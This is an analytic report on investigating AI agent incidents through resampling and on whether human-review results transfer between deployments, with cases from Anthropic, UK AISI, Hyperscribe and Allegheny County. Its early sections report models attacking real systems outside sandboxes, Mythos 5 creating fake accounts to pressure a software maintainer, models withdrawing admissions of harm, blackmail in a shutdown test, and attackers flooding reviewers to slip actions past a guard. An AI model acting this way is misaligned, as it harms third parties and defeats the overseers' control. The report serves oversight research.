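Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real, so the July explanation fitted its behaviour badly. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of re-runs in which the model engaged with the company's system fell only from 69 to 67 percent. A banner on the system stating that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23 percent, and most of the remaining engagement was reading rather than altering. A more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. These results support the claim that the attack depended on the model treating it as authorised.

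Resampling undermined the most reassuring part of the July account, that the internal research model stopped after recognising a real company. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of re-runs. That fell to zero when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one or made other identifying details look fake. So the model needed evidence that the company was real to stop at that point, but that evidence was rarely enough.

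The model might still have stopped later. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. If the model had settled on a fixed interpretation in the re-runs that continued, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. In either case, the original stop was weak evidence that newer models behave better, because the model usually continued when re-run from the same point.

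Anthropic got much better results by adding an instruction to the record that let the model end the task, without penalty, if a failure in the environment had made it impossible. With this instruction, the model ended the task within four turns in every re-run that started shortly after the target went down. It did so within ten turns in 40 percent of the re-runs that started later, when it was considering whether the internet was real. A way to exit was therefore effective if the model had it early. The Opus 4.6 incident suggests that the exit also has to work, since that model repeatedly tried to use one that didn't, but Anthropic has not resampled that transcript.

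Developers can also go further back and re-run part of the training. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks in which the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. In simulated tests scored from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the retrained model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This supports the claim that the exercises reduce biased reasoning in such tests, but it doesn't establish that the retrained model would have left PyPI alone.

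Anthropic also ran its monitors on the recorded transcripts and found that some would have caught all three incidents it studied in depth, while others would have missed one.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Things besides the truth can affect a model's account of its reasons. Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might do real harm. The model admitted the possibility 13 percent of the time when asked normally and 27 percent when told that no operator would read the answer. When it admitted some risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered that to 1 or 2 percent when asked to justify continuing, though it had received no new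 evidence.

Tools that inspect a model's internal activity gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive because the tools can produce false descriptions.

An investigation of another incident found a similar gap between words and actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it.

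In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed that run from just before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, the test software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary, and the AISI researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it resume the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

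Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. But the result depended on the wording of the question, and this pattern was clear in just three models when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real. The two investigations are also not fully independent, because AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings.

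Stated reasons can also make a model look worse than it is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reviews ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one experiment, models blackmailed people who were about to delete them, and some of their reasoning expressed a wish to survive. Removing an instruction to consider threats to its own goals reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 to 18 percent. In related work, sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the rate of blackmail. An investigator who only read the reasoning might have blamed a wish to survive and overlooked the instruction.

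Researchers can measure the effect of a sentence in a model's reasoning by resampling from the point where it occurs. *Thought Anchors* (2025) defines the *counterfactual importance* of a sentence *S* as

importance(*S*) = *D*ₖₗ[*p*(*A*′ | *T* ≉ *S*) ‖ *p*(*A*)]

Here *p*(*A*) is the distribution of final outcomes when *S* is present. To find the other distribution, researchers delete *S*, let the model write a replacement *T* and everything after it, and keep only the runs in which *T* differs in meaning from *S*. *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. If a model attacks in 80 percent of runs with *S* and 20 percent without it, the importance is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2), or 0.83. If it attacks equally often either way, the importance is zero.

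A relevant idea can still get a low score. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that models often write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. Deleting one remark by Mythos 5 that the internet was simulated might have changed nothing because the model would have repeated it. *Thought Branches* therefore proposes a second measure that uses only runs in which the idea never reappears. Redundancy causes a related problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer when re-run from any step. No step then appears to improve the model's chances, though the model may have needed some of them.

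### Limits of re-running

A re-run soon departs from the record, and from then on nobody knows what the real tools would have returned. Both investigations had another AI model invent the responses. An invented response may be wrong in a way that changes what the re-run model does next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends saving the files on the agent's machine as well as the transcript, but even those files can't restore a live service such as PyPI to its state on the day.

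AI models also graded most of the results, and the grading affects the numbers. In the experiment with realistic signs, about 45 percent of unmodified re-runs from action 67 went outside the sandbox within five turns. In a separate experiment from the same point, Mythos 5 went ahead on the next turn about 77 percent of the time. The graders presumably used different criteria. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient will often be so in both conditions.

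A re-run also keeps everything the model did before the starting point, so a re-run from action 67 can't show how likely the model was to reach action 67. Some of the misbehaviour may come from the model continuing what it had already started. The problem is worse when researchers give the transcript to a different model, which has to continue from actions it never chose. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed on the next turn in every re-run of the Mythos 5 transcript but in almost no re-runs of the internal research model's transcript, so using only one of the transcripts would have given a misleading picture of Opus 5.

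Starting from scratch in a fully simulated environment avoids this, but makes it easier for the model to notice the simulation. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated something about the situation as fake. Suspicion can also reduce misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues think the newer Opus 5.5 may have done better partly because its reasoning showed more awareness of a possible alignment test, and they excluded GPT-6 Astra from these experiments because it suspected a simulation too often. They still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also said this when it was on the real internet.

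Resampling also requires the original model. If the provider has retired it or updated it under the same name, a re-run tests a different model. Alibaba could have made such an update during Deng's study. Outside investigators depend on the developer for access, and a company that buys an agent may have neither the model nor a complete transcript.

The people and institutions in a deployment can't be re-run. Larkfield could restart its agent at 14:05 without the refusal, but it can't return the reviewer to 14:02 with no memory of the case. Showing the same request to a colleague would test the colleague's judgment rather than the reviewer's. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Re-running Mythos 5 won't reveal how that misunderstanding arose or why nobody noticed it for months. An investigator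 would need emails, configuration logs and interviews to find out.

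## Decide whether the result will hold in another deployment

Suppose investigators have shown that review prevents losses at Larkfield, and a hospital that uses the same agent wants to know whether to copy the review process. Resampling can't show whether review would work there, because the hospital has different reviewers, tasks and records. The hospital needs some other reason to expect the same result.

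One possible reason is *statistical generalisation*, which uses a sample to draw conclusions about the population it came from. If Larkfield's engineers check 500 randomly chosen requests out of 40,000, they can calculate how far the 500 are likely to differ from the rest. They can't extend the calculation to the hospital, because nobody drew Larkfield at random from a list of organizations.

In his textbook *Case Study Research*, Robert Yin argues that case studies should aim for *analytic generalisation*, which means generalising from a case to a theory. He compares a case study to an experiment. Chemists use an experiment to support or reject a theory and then apply the theory elsewhere, rather than treating the experiment as a sample from all possible experiments.

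### Is analytic generalisation more than a hypothesis?

Review may have prevented losses at Larkfield because reviewers could compare each request with the client's written instructions, because the reviewers were experienced, or because the database commands were short and easy to read. The success there fits all three explanations equally well. They lead to different predictions for a hospital with experienced staff and no written instructions, and more successes at Larkfield won't show which is right.

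Evidence about how the mechanism produced its result can help. If reviewers who skipped the instructions missed most of the dangerous requests, the instructions probably mattered at Larkfield, but it would still be unclear whether they would matter at the hospital.

Yin's remedy is to test the theory on further cases. In a *literal replication*, researchers predict the same result at a similar site. In a *theoretical replication*, they predict a different result for a reason they state beforehand. If review succeeded at a second company that had written instructions and failed at a third that had none, the theory would have passed two tests it could have failed. Beach, Camacho and Siewert (2022) develop a related strategy for process tracing in *Going beyond the single case*, because researchers who use that method have paid less attention to external than to internal validity.

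One case is sometimes enough to support a generalisation. Cartwright (2011) points out that one good experiment on the charge of an electron generalises to all electrons. The colour of a bird only sometimes generalises to other birds, and she calls causal connections "dicey". Generalising a result requires a reason to believe that it carries over, and that reason has to come from outside the experiment. Without it, an analytic generalisation from one deployment is only a hypothesis, though a useful one if it specifies the conditions under which the mechanism should fail.

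Two copies of the same classifier will nearly always give the same verdict on the same text, so Larkfield's classifier results for a particular input should hold at the hospital. But the hospital will have different inputs and different reviewers, and reviewers vary more than copies of software do.

### Why a nutrition programme failed in Bangladesh

Cartwright (2012) writes in *Will This Policy Work for You?* that the road from learning that a policy works somewhere to predicting that it will work for us is "long and tortuous".

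Her argument starts from an equation for the outcome *Y* of each person or task *u*:

*Y*(*u*) = *a*(*u*) + *b*(*u*)*X*(*u*) + *W*(*u*)

*X* is the treatment, and *a* and *W* cover everything else that affects the outcome. *b* is how much the treatment contributes for that particular *u*, and it depends on the support factors. A trial measures only the average of *b*.

Suppose review at Larkfield raises the share of tasks that end well by 12 percentage points when the client has given written instructions and has no effect otherwise. If half of Larkfield's tasks have instructions, the average effect in the trial will be 6 points. If only a tenth of the hospital's tasks have them, review there will add 1.2 points. The hospital could gain the full 12 by requiring written instructions for every task. Cartwright therefore objects to the common advice to look for trials in settings similar to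 one's own. In her view, a policymaker should aim for a *good* mix of support factors, not the same mix as in the study.

Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children better. Education achieves little if a family has no food, so the programme also supplied some. Malnutrition fell significantly, and evaluators attributed half to three quarters of the fall in the programme's areas to this and other nutrition programmes.

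The World Bank then funded a project in Bangladesh on the same model. Carers there learned more about nutrition, but an assessment by the charity Save the Children found that after six years malnutrition was as common in project areas as elsewhere. The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) was slightly more favourable and found a limited impact.

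The obvious support factor, food, was present in both places, but according to Cartwright the same things played different roles. The project's food added to what children ate in Tamil Nadu, while families in Bangladesh often gave it to the child and passed the child's usual share to someone else. Mothers in Tamil Nadu could act on what they learned, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and a mother-in-law who lived with the family ran the household. So India and Bangladesh may have shared the principle that children eat better when a well-informed person controls the food and puts the child first, but teaching mothers met those conditions only in India.

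The World Bank's evidence partly supports this account. The Bank found that 32 percent of women had shared their food supplement, and that the project's appraisal document mentioned mothers 35 times but husbands and mothers-in-law only once each. But the Bank also found that the project had delivered its services badly. About 70 percent of the children who qualified for extra food didn't get it. More than a third of the women whose children did get it had received no advice on nutrition. When evaluators showed ten of the project's community workers a growth chart of a child who was growing adequately, none interpreted it correctly. These failures could have caused much of the disappointing result even if mothers had controlled all the food.

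If a hospital copied Larkfield's review and got poor results, there would be the same ambiguity about the cause. Its staff might have skipped half the reviews, or they might have done them all without being able to play the role that Larkfield's reviewers do. A reviewer at Larkfield has the client's instructions and can block a command. A junior nurse who approves requests from a senior doctor's agent is also called a reviewer, but may have neither the information nor the authority.

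People could have found some of these problems in Bangladesh beforehand. British aid officials had asked for a better understanding of malnutrition there before anyone designed a large project. Howard White, who assessed the project for the World Bank, learned about the influence of mothers-in-law from existing anthropological research. The Bank still decided to expand the project nationwide before anyone had evaluated it thoroughly.

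### The extrapolator's circle

Studying the new setting first raises a problem that philosophers call the *extrapolator's circle*. To be confident that review will work at the hospital, someone has to know that its staff will open alerts, check requests and refuse dangerous ones, and that their refusals will prevent losses. But anyone who knows this already knows that review will work there and doesn't need the Larkfield study.

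In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed *comparative process tracing*, a method for judging whether a result will hold elsewhere. Researchers first establish each step of the mechanism in the place where they can study it. They then compare the two places only at the steps where an important difference is likely. If every effect has to pass through one late step, checking that step can reveal whether anything important went wrong earlier. *Models and mechanisms*, which proposes the method for research on animals, requires any account of extrapolation to explain how to extrapolate both despite relevant differences and with limited information about the target.

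Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, describes how researchers knew that aflatoxin caused cancer in rats but had not found the same effect in mice. Deliberately exposing people to it would have been unethical, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process it. Mice were extremely effective at detoxifying it at a particular stage, while rats and humans were not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same type of mutation as rats. Researchers therefore concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, and they did so without tracing the whole process in a living person.

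Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, accepts that this is promising but doubts that it helps much with new policies. People had already eaten food containing aflatoxin, and those who had were more likely to develop liver cancer. It was unclear whether aflatoxin was responsible, because many of them also had hepatitis B, another major cause. A government that has never handed out mosquito nets has no such data, so it can't tell from its statistics whether people would hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing, as has happened elsewhere. Handing out nets to find out would mean running the study again.

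Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately. Researchers could expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask local people how they would use a net. People may overestimate how carefully they would follow instructions, or give the answer that gets them free nets, so he recommends checking their answers against other sources.

The hospital can do better by rehearsing with 50 planted requests, as Larkfield could. Any benefit from catching a request depends on the reviewer refusing it, so refusal is the late step to check. Suppose the hospital's staff refuse 12 of the 50, compared with 30 at Larkfield. Their detection rate is then probably between 14 and 37 percent, well below Larkfield's 60 percent, so the hospital shouldn't expect Larkfield's results. It wouldn't yet know why its rate was lower, but it could investigate before relying on review.

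This mostly avoids the circularity, because the rehearsal needs far fewer requests than a trial that measures actual losses. The rehearsal doesn't show whether the refusals prevent losses. If the hospital has hourly backups, many of the refused commands would have done little lasting damage, but its engineers can check the backups without any reviewers.

### Reweight the results for a different mix of tasks

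If the hospital differs from Larkfield only in its mix of tasks, it can adjust Larkfield's results arithmetically. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such adjustments are legitimate. In their opening example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, then

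*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_*z* *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means that someone sets the treatment to *x*, and *z* is the age group. An asterisk marks the new population. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

Suppose review catches 60 percent of errors in routine tasks and 20 percent in novel ones. The table applies the formula to two workplaces, assuming that errors are equally common in both kinds of task.

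| | 90% of tasks are routine | 40% of tasks are routine |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from routine tasks | 0.9 × 60% = 54% | 0.4 × 60% = 24% |
| Contribution from novel tasks | 0.1 × 20% = 2% | 0.6 × 20% = 12% |
| **Share of all errors caught** | **56%** | **36%** |

The assumption about errors matters because each kind of task should be weighted by its share of the errors rather than its share of the tasks. If errors are five times as common in novel tasks, routine tasks contain 64 percent of the errors at the first workplace and 12 percent at the second, and the catch rates fall to about 46 and 25 percent.

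The formula also assumes that reviewers at the new site catch the same share of errors within each kind of task. Pearl and Bareinboim show that this can fail when *z* is only a stand-in for what matters. If researchers in their example had recorded language skills instead of age, people in New York and Los Angeles with the same skills might differ widely in age and therefore respond differently. Larkfield, for example, might sort its tasks by the length of the request because its short requests are usually routine. At a hospital, short requests might come from doctors in an emergency, and the 60 percent catch rate would not apply to them.

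Review must also leave the mix of tasks unchanged. If an agent responds to review by splitting a novel task into several steps that each look routine, weights based on the hospital's mix before review will be wrong. The study must also have included every kind of task that the hospital has. If Larkfield's agent never handled medication records, there is no catch rate for them to use in the formula.

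Khosrowi goes further, objecting that reweighting adjusts for differences in how common a factor is, but not for differences in what the factor does or in the causal structure itself. For example, experience might make Larkfield's reviewers more accurate, while the hospital's most experienced staff have the least time and approve requests without reading them. Adjusting for the hospital's larger number of experienced reviewers would then move the forecast in the wrong direction.

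The formula is still useful because anyone who applies it has to state their assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The hospital can't check a warning that "results may not generalise", but a rehearsal could refute the assumption that its staff catch 60 percent of errors in routine tasks.

### One site cannot show how much sites differ

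Even after reweighting, the hospital will differ from Larkfield in ways nobody has measured. The more the effect of review varies between sites, the less certain the forecast should be, but a study of one site can't measure that variation.

Suppose Larkfield's trial finds that review raises the share of tasks that end well by 6 points, with a standard error of 2. If the true effect is identical everywhere, the hospital can expect an effect of 6 ± 1.96 × 2, or roughly 2 to 10 points. Now suppose instead that the difference between the true effects at Larkfield and the hospital has a standard deviation of 5 points. The two sources of uncertainty combine:

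6 ± 1.96 × √(2² + 5²) = 6 ± 10.6

The range is now roughly −5 to 17 points, and review has a 13 percent chance of doing more harm than good at the hospital. Both forecasts use the same data and differ only in an assumption about other sites.

A larger trial at Larkfield would barely narrow the range. Even with a standard error of zero, it would be −4 to 16. Larkfield's result is the sum of the average effect across sites, Larkfield's own departure from that average, and chance. More data from Larkfield would reduce the part due to chance, but couldn't separate the other two.

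The range of −5 to 17 may be too narrow. If every site varies around a common average with a standard deviation of 5, both Larkfield and the hospital may differ from that average, and the range widens to −8 to 20. The value of 6 may also be the wrong centre, because organizations that volunteer for a study may get better results than others, as Opower's first utilities did.

Measuring how much results vary between sites requires data from several sites, and a handful gives only a rough estimate. If the results from five sites, each measured very precisely, had a standard deviation of 5, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 3 to 14. Larkfield could start by comparing its results for different clients, but those clients share the same reviewers and software, so their results would probably vary less than results from separate companies.

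Results from other fields suggest that a standard deviation of 5 isn't too large. The economist Eva Vivalt collected more than 600 evaluations of development programmes for *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020). For the median combination of programme and outcome, someone who used one study to predict another would get the direction of the effect right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent in the Larkfield example with a standard deviation of 5. Some of Vivalt's mismatches will be due to chance, and the direction changes easily when effects are close to zero, so the 61 percent doesn't apply directly to human review. She also found smaller effects in programmes run by governments than in those run by academics or charities. An oversight mechanism that works when its inventors operate it may likewise be less effective when an ordinary IT department takes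 over.

### What changes between AI deployments

**Model updates.** A developer may replace the agent's model within months of a study, which can change the catch rate even if the reviewers stay the same. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of an agent's errors in routine tasks and 20 percent of its errors in novel ones. If the agent makes 90 routine errors and 10 novel ones, reviewers catch 56 of the 100. If an update then eliminates 80 of the routine errors, they catch 8 of the remaining 20, or 40 percent. Fewer errors get through (12 instead of 44), but a company that expected review to catch more than half of the remaining errors would be wrong.

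Changing the model that does the overseeing can also change the result. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a guard that scores an agent's proposed actions for risk and sends the risky ones to a human. On a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, the least costly policy with Anthropic's Haiku model was to send everything to the human. With the stronger Sonnet model, the guard could safely approve a few actions itself. A threshold tuned at one company may therefore be wrong for another that uses a different model.

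**Reviewer workload.** Turan also simulated what happens when reviewers get tired. The probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and only a fifth from the 65th onwards. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard approved them or because the reviewer did.

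| Reviewer's capacity | Every action sent to the reviewer | Best policy | Actions sent under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

The guard and the actions are identical in every row, but the results depend heavily on the reviewer. If Larkfield's reviewers had a capacity of 25 requests a day and saw 20, they would catch every dangerous one. If the hospital gave equally good reviewers 80 requests a day, they would catch about 65 percent of the dangerous ones. A report that gives a catch rate without the number of requests per reviewer leaves out a support factor.

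Turan emphasises that these results come from a model, and the finding that it is best to send reviewers fewer actions follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's planted-command test supports the direction of the effect, since testers did worse later in a session. But they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so the model greatly overestimates fresh reviewers, who catch everything in the simulation. The formula also has no term for rest, so it can't be used to estimate how much a break would help.

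Reweighting the catch rates by the new site's mix of tasks assumes that the mix is fixed, but an adversarial user can choose it. If review catches 60 percent of errors in routine tasks and 20 percent in novel ones, an attacker who knows this will use novel tasks. Review would then catch at most 20 percent of errors, and fewer if the attacker can find the novel tasks that reviewers handle worst.

An attacker can also use up the reviewers' capacity. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 percent of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent only 26 percent, the attack began to succeed at about 100 harmless actions, and by 250 it succeeded as often as under the stricter policy. A trial with honest users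 would not have revealed this weakness in either policy.

Wide adoption can have a similar effect without any attacker. Steel warns that an intervention may change the system that made it work. Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village, which let farmers grow two rice crops a year and at first made nearly everyone better off. But landowners had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines and stopped hiring their poorer neighbours. If human review became standard, developers might train agents on reviewers' decisions, and the agents could get better at writing requests that people approve.

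A result may not hold in a deployment where mistakes do more harm. A study of billing records may include no errors that could kill a patient, so it can't show how often the mechanism would catch them. The best policy also depends on how bad a miss is. Turan counted letting through the most dangerous kind of action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and notes that a smaller ratio would have weakened the case for sending nearly everything to a human. A hospital might choose a much larger ratio.

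People may disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had an AI model judge the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may disagree more or less than that, but if Larkfield is pragmatic and the hospital is cautious, their catch rates will be based on different sets of dangerous actions.

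### Does Hyperscribe's governance framework depend on its architecture?

Authors sometimes claim, without testing it, that a result will transfer to other deployments. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for overseeing Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to medical consultations and updates patients' electronic records. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study and employs or contracts with several of the study's authors. The oversight system combines scoring criteria written by clinicians, user feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking. Before releasing any change, engineers test it on 823 cases.

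Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the framework on one agent in one record system, and that Hyperscribe is designed differently from other medical scribes. They still state that the framework is "not architecture-dependent".

The study's data can't establish whether the result will hold in another deployment, because every version tested had the same basic architecture. Half the notes came from OpenAI's models and half from Anthropic's, which is some evidence for the narrower claim that the framework works with more than one supplier's models.

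Shah and colleagues' explanation of why the framework works also suggests that its success depends on Hyperscribe's design. Hyperscribe turns speech into a transcript, then instructions, then structured data, then changes to the record, and it can log each stage. When it recorded a father's psychiatric problems as his daughter's, engineers traced the error to the instructions for one stage. They rewrote those instructions without having to revise the other stages, and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. Shah and colleagues credit Hyperscribe's structured outputs and visible intermediate steps with making governance "tractable", and observe that the same advantages are hard to get from systems that produce free text by opaque reasoning. These features are what Cartwright calls support factors.

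Shah and colleagues suggest a more charitable reading, in which the framework needs only *some* way to locate the source of an error, and other systems could provide a different one. Like the principle that children eat better when a well-informed person controls the food, this may hold everywhere and still be of little help to someone whose system has no way to locate errors.

Parts of the framework would probably transfer. The clinicians' criteria apply to a finished note, so an evaluator could use them to score a free-text scribe. Writing and checking the criteria took 919 hours of clinicians' time, which may be a bigger obstacle for a small company than a different architecture.

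It is also unclear how much the framework improved Hyperscribe. The median score was 84.0 percent at the start and between 83.3 and 83.9 percent after each of three rounds of engineering changes. It rose to 94.7 percent when the company switched to newer underlying models, and stayed there. Shah and colleagues recognise that better models seem to have contributed more than changes to prompts or data formats. The framework was useful for measuring the improvement, but a company with the same framework and no better model to switch to might have stayed at about 84 percent.

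The evidence from users is more favourable. Reports of errors fell from 78.6 percent of feedback in September to 30.0 percent in December, and complaints about particular faults nearly disappeared after engineers addressed those faults. But users left only 107 comments in three months, and the percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. They also measure errors as a share of feedback rather than of consultations, so more praise would lower them even if errors were just as common.

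A theoretical replication would test the claim more fairly. Researchers could apply the framework to a scribe that writes free text in a single step, then count how many reported errors its engineers can trace to a cause and fix without creating new ones. If Hyperscribe's architecture is a support factor, these engineers should trace and fix far fewer errors than Hyperscribe's engineers did.

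## A worked case: human review of risk scores in Allegheny County

Few AI deployments have been studied as much as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that gives each report of possible child neglect a risk score. Since August 2016, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The county Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use. The oversight mechanism is the staff, who can overrule the tool.

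### The score and the people who can overrule it

When someone calls the county's hotline, a call screener takes the report and looks up the family in the county's records. State law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those alleging physical or sexual abuse. The rest, which made up 79 percent of the total in 2017, include reports of neglect, truancy and drug use by parents. For these, staff can "screen in" the family for an investigation or screen it out.

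The original version of the tool made two predictions about each child: whether the county would receive another report, and whether it would remove the child from home. Each prediction was scored from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score for any child in the family on either prediction. A removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, staff could still screen the family out. They screened in 61 percent of the reports that scored in the mandatory range between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

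Accounts of the supervisor's role differ. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, write that screeners make the decision themselves and need a supervisor's approval only to screen out a flagged family. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, write that screeners make recommendations and supervisors are responsible for the final decision. If the second account is right, a record of decisions can show that someone rejected the score, but not whether it was the screener or the supervisor.

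Most studies of the tool measure whether staff decide better with a score than without one, which evaluates the tool. Evaluating human review would require comparing staff who can overrule the score with a system that follows it automatically. No study described here ran that comparison as an experiment, so the evidence on oversight comes from an accident and from calculations.

Allegheny is not a typical agency. The county says its tool was the first of its kind in child welfare. It gives data to outside researchers, and it disclosed a technical fault in the tool, a step that De-Arteaga and colleagues say organizations seldom take. An agency this open may also train its staff unusually well, in which case human review would work better there than at most agencies.

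### Did staff follow wrong scores?

After the tool launched, a fault made some database queries return zero, so the tool ignored part of some families' history. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high. Researchers could later compare the scores staff had seen with recalculated ones. This made the fault a rare natural experiment, because showing staff wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical.

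De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those without a score and those on which staff had no choice. The table compares their results with what three explanations predict.

| | If staff obeyed the score | If staff ignored it | If staff weighed it against other information | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did decisions change when the tool arrived? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes. The screen-in rate for the highest-risk families rose from 58% to 71% |
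| Among families with the same displayed score, did staff screen in more of those whose score was too low? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, almost 60% against about 30% |

The results are consistent with staff weighing the score against other information. Staff also seem to have been right to look past the low scores. Investigators did not see the score, and in the 11 to 15 range they accepted for services more than half of the families whose risk had been underestimated, compared with 15 percent of the others.

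If the tool did not cause the rise from 58 to 71 percent, the table does not rule out the possibility that staff ignored the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool because it began in the month of the launch and they saw no other policy change at that time. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several rule changes that accompanied full implementation in December 2016, such as which families must receive a home visit before the decision. The highest-risk families whose displayed scores were too low were also screened in about as often as those with the flag. Staff may have fully compensated for the fault, or the score may have had little influence on them.

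The recalculated scores could also reflect information that arrived after the call, such as a change in who was thought to have harmed the child. If investigations produced some of that information, some families' risk would look underestimated *because* staff had screened them in. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had little effect on the scores.

Finally, staff were much worse at catching scores that were too high, and the pattern was clear only in the highest range. They screened in 66 percent of all flagged families and 57 percent of those wrongly flagged. If one flag in five was wrong, staff would have overruled 43 percent of the wrong flags and 32 percent of the correct ones, a modest difference. Most wrongly flagged families still faced an investigation, though some of the calls may have justified one.

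Staff apparently corrected for the fault without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected it if the tool had displayed the information behind each score. They also note that these screeners could consult the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. New screeners lack that experience, and the county replaced the original model in November 2018, so the result may not apply to human review there today.

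### What counts as a correct override?

In the study of the fault, an override looks correct if it brings the decision closer to the recalculated score. But a score can be calculated correctly and still be a bad guide to the decision. A family with a long history may score 20 when the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. Screening that family out is the right decision, but it would look like an error when compared with the score.

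Later events don't settle the matter either. If staff screen a child out, nobody investigates, so any neglect may stay hidden. Removal from home results from official decisions, and another report means only that someone called again. An investigation can also affect whether either of these happens.

Staff may also be aiming for something other than what the tool predicts. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report that Allegheny's workers disagreed with which outcomes the tool predicts and how accuracy is measured. The researchers compare judging workers by the tool's targets to scoring a player at "a game they are not actually playing".

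*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. These are evidence about tools of this kind, but not necessarily about Allegheny's. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match it. These may be good reasons, but people can also come up with them after making up their minds, so the transcripts can't show that the overrides were correct.

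### Racial disparities with and without human discretion

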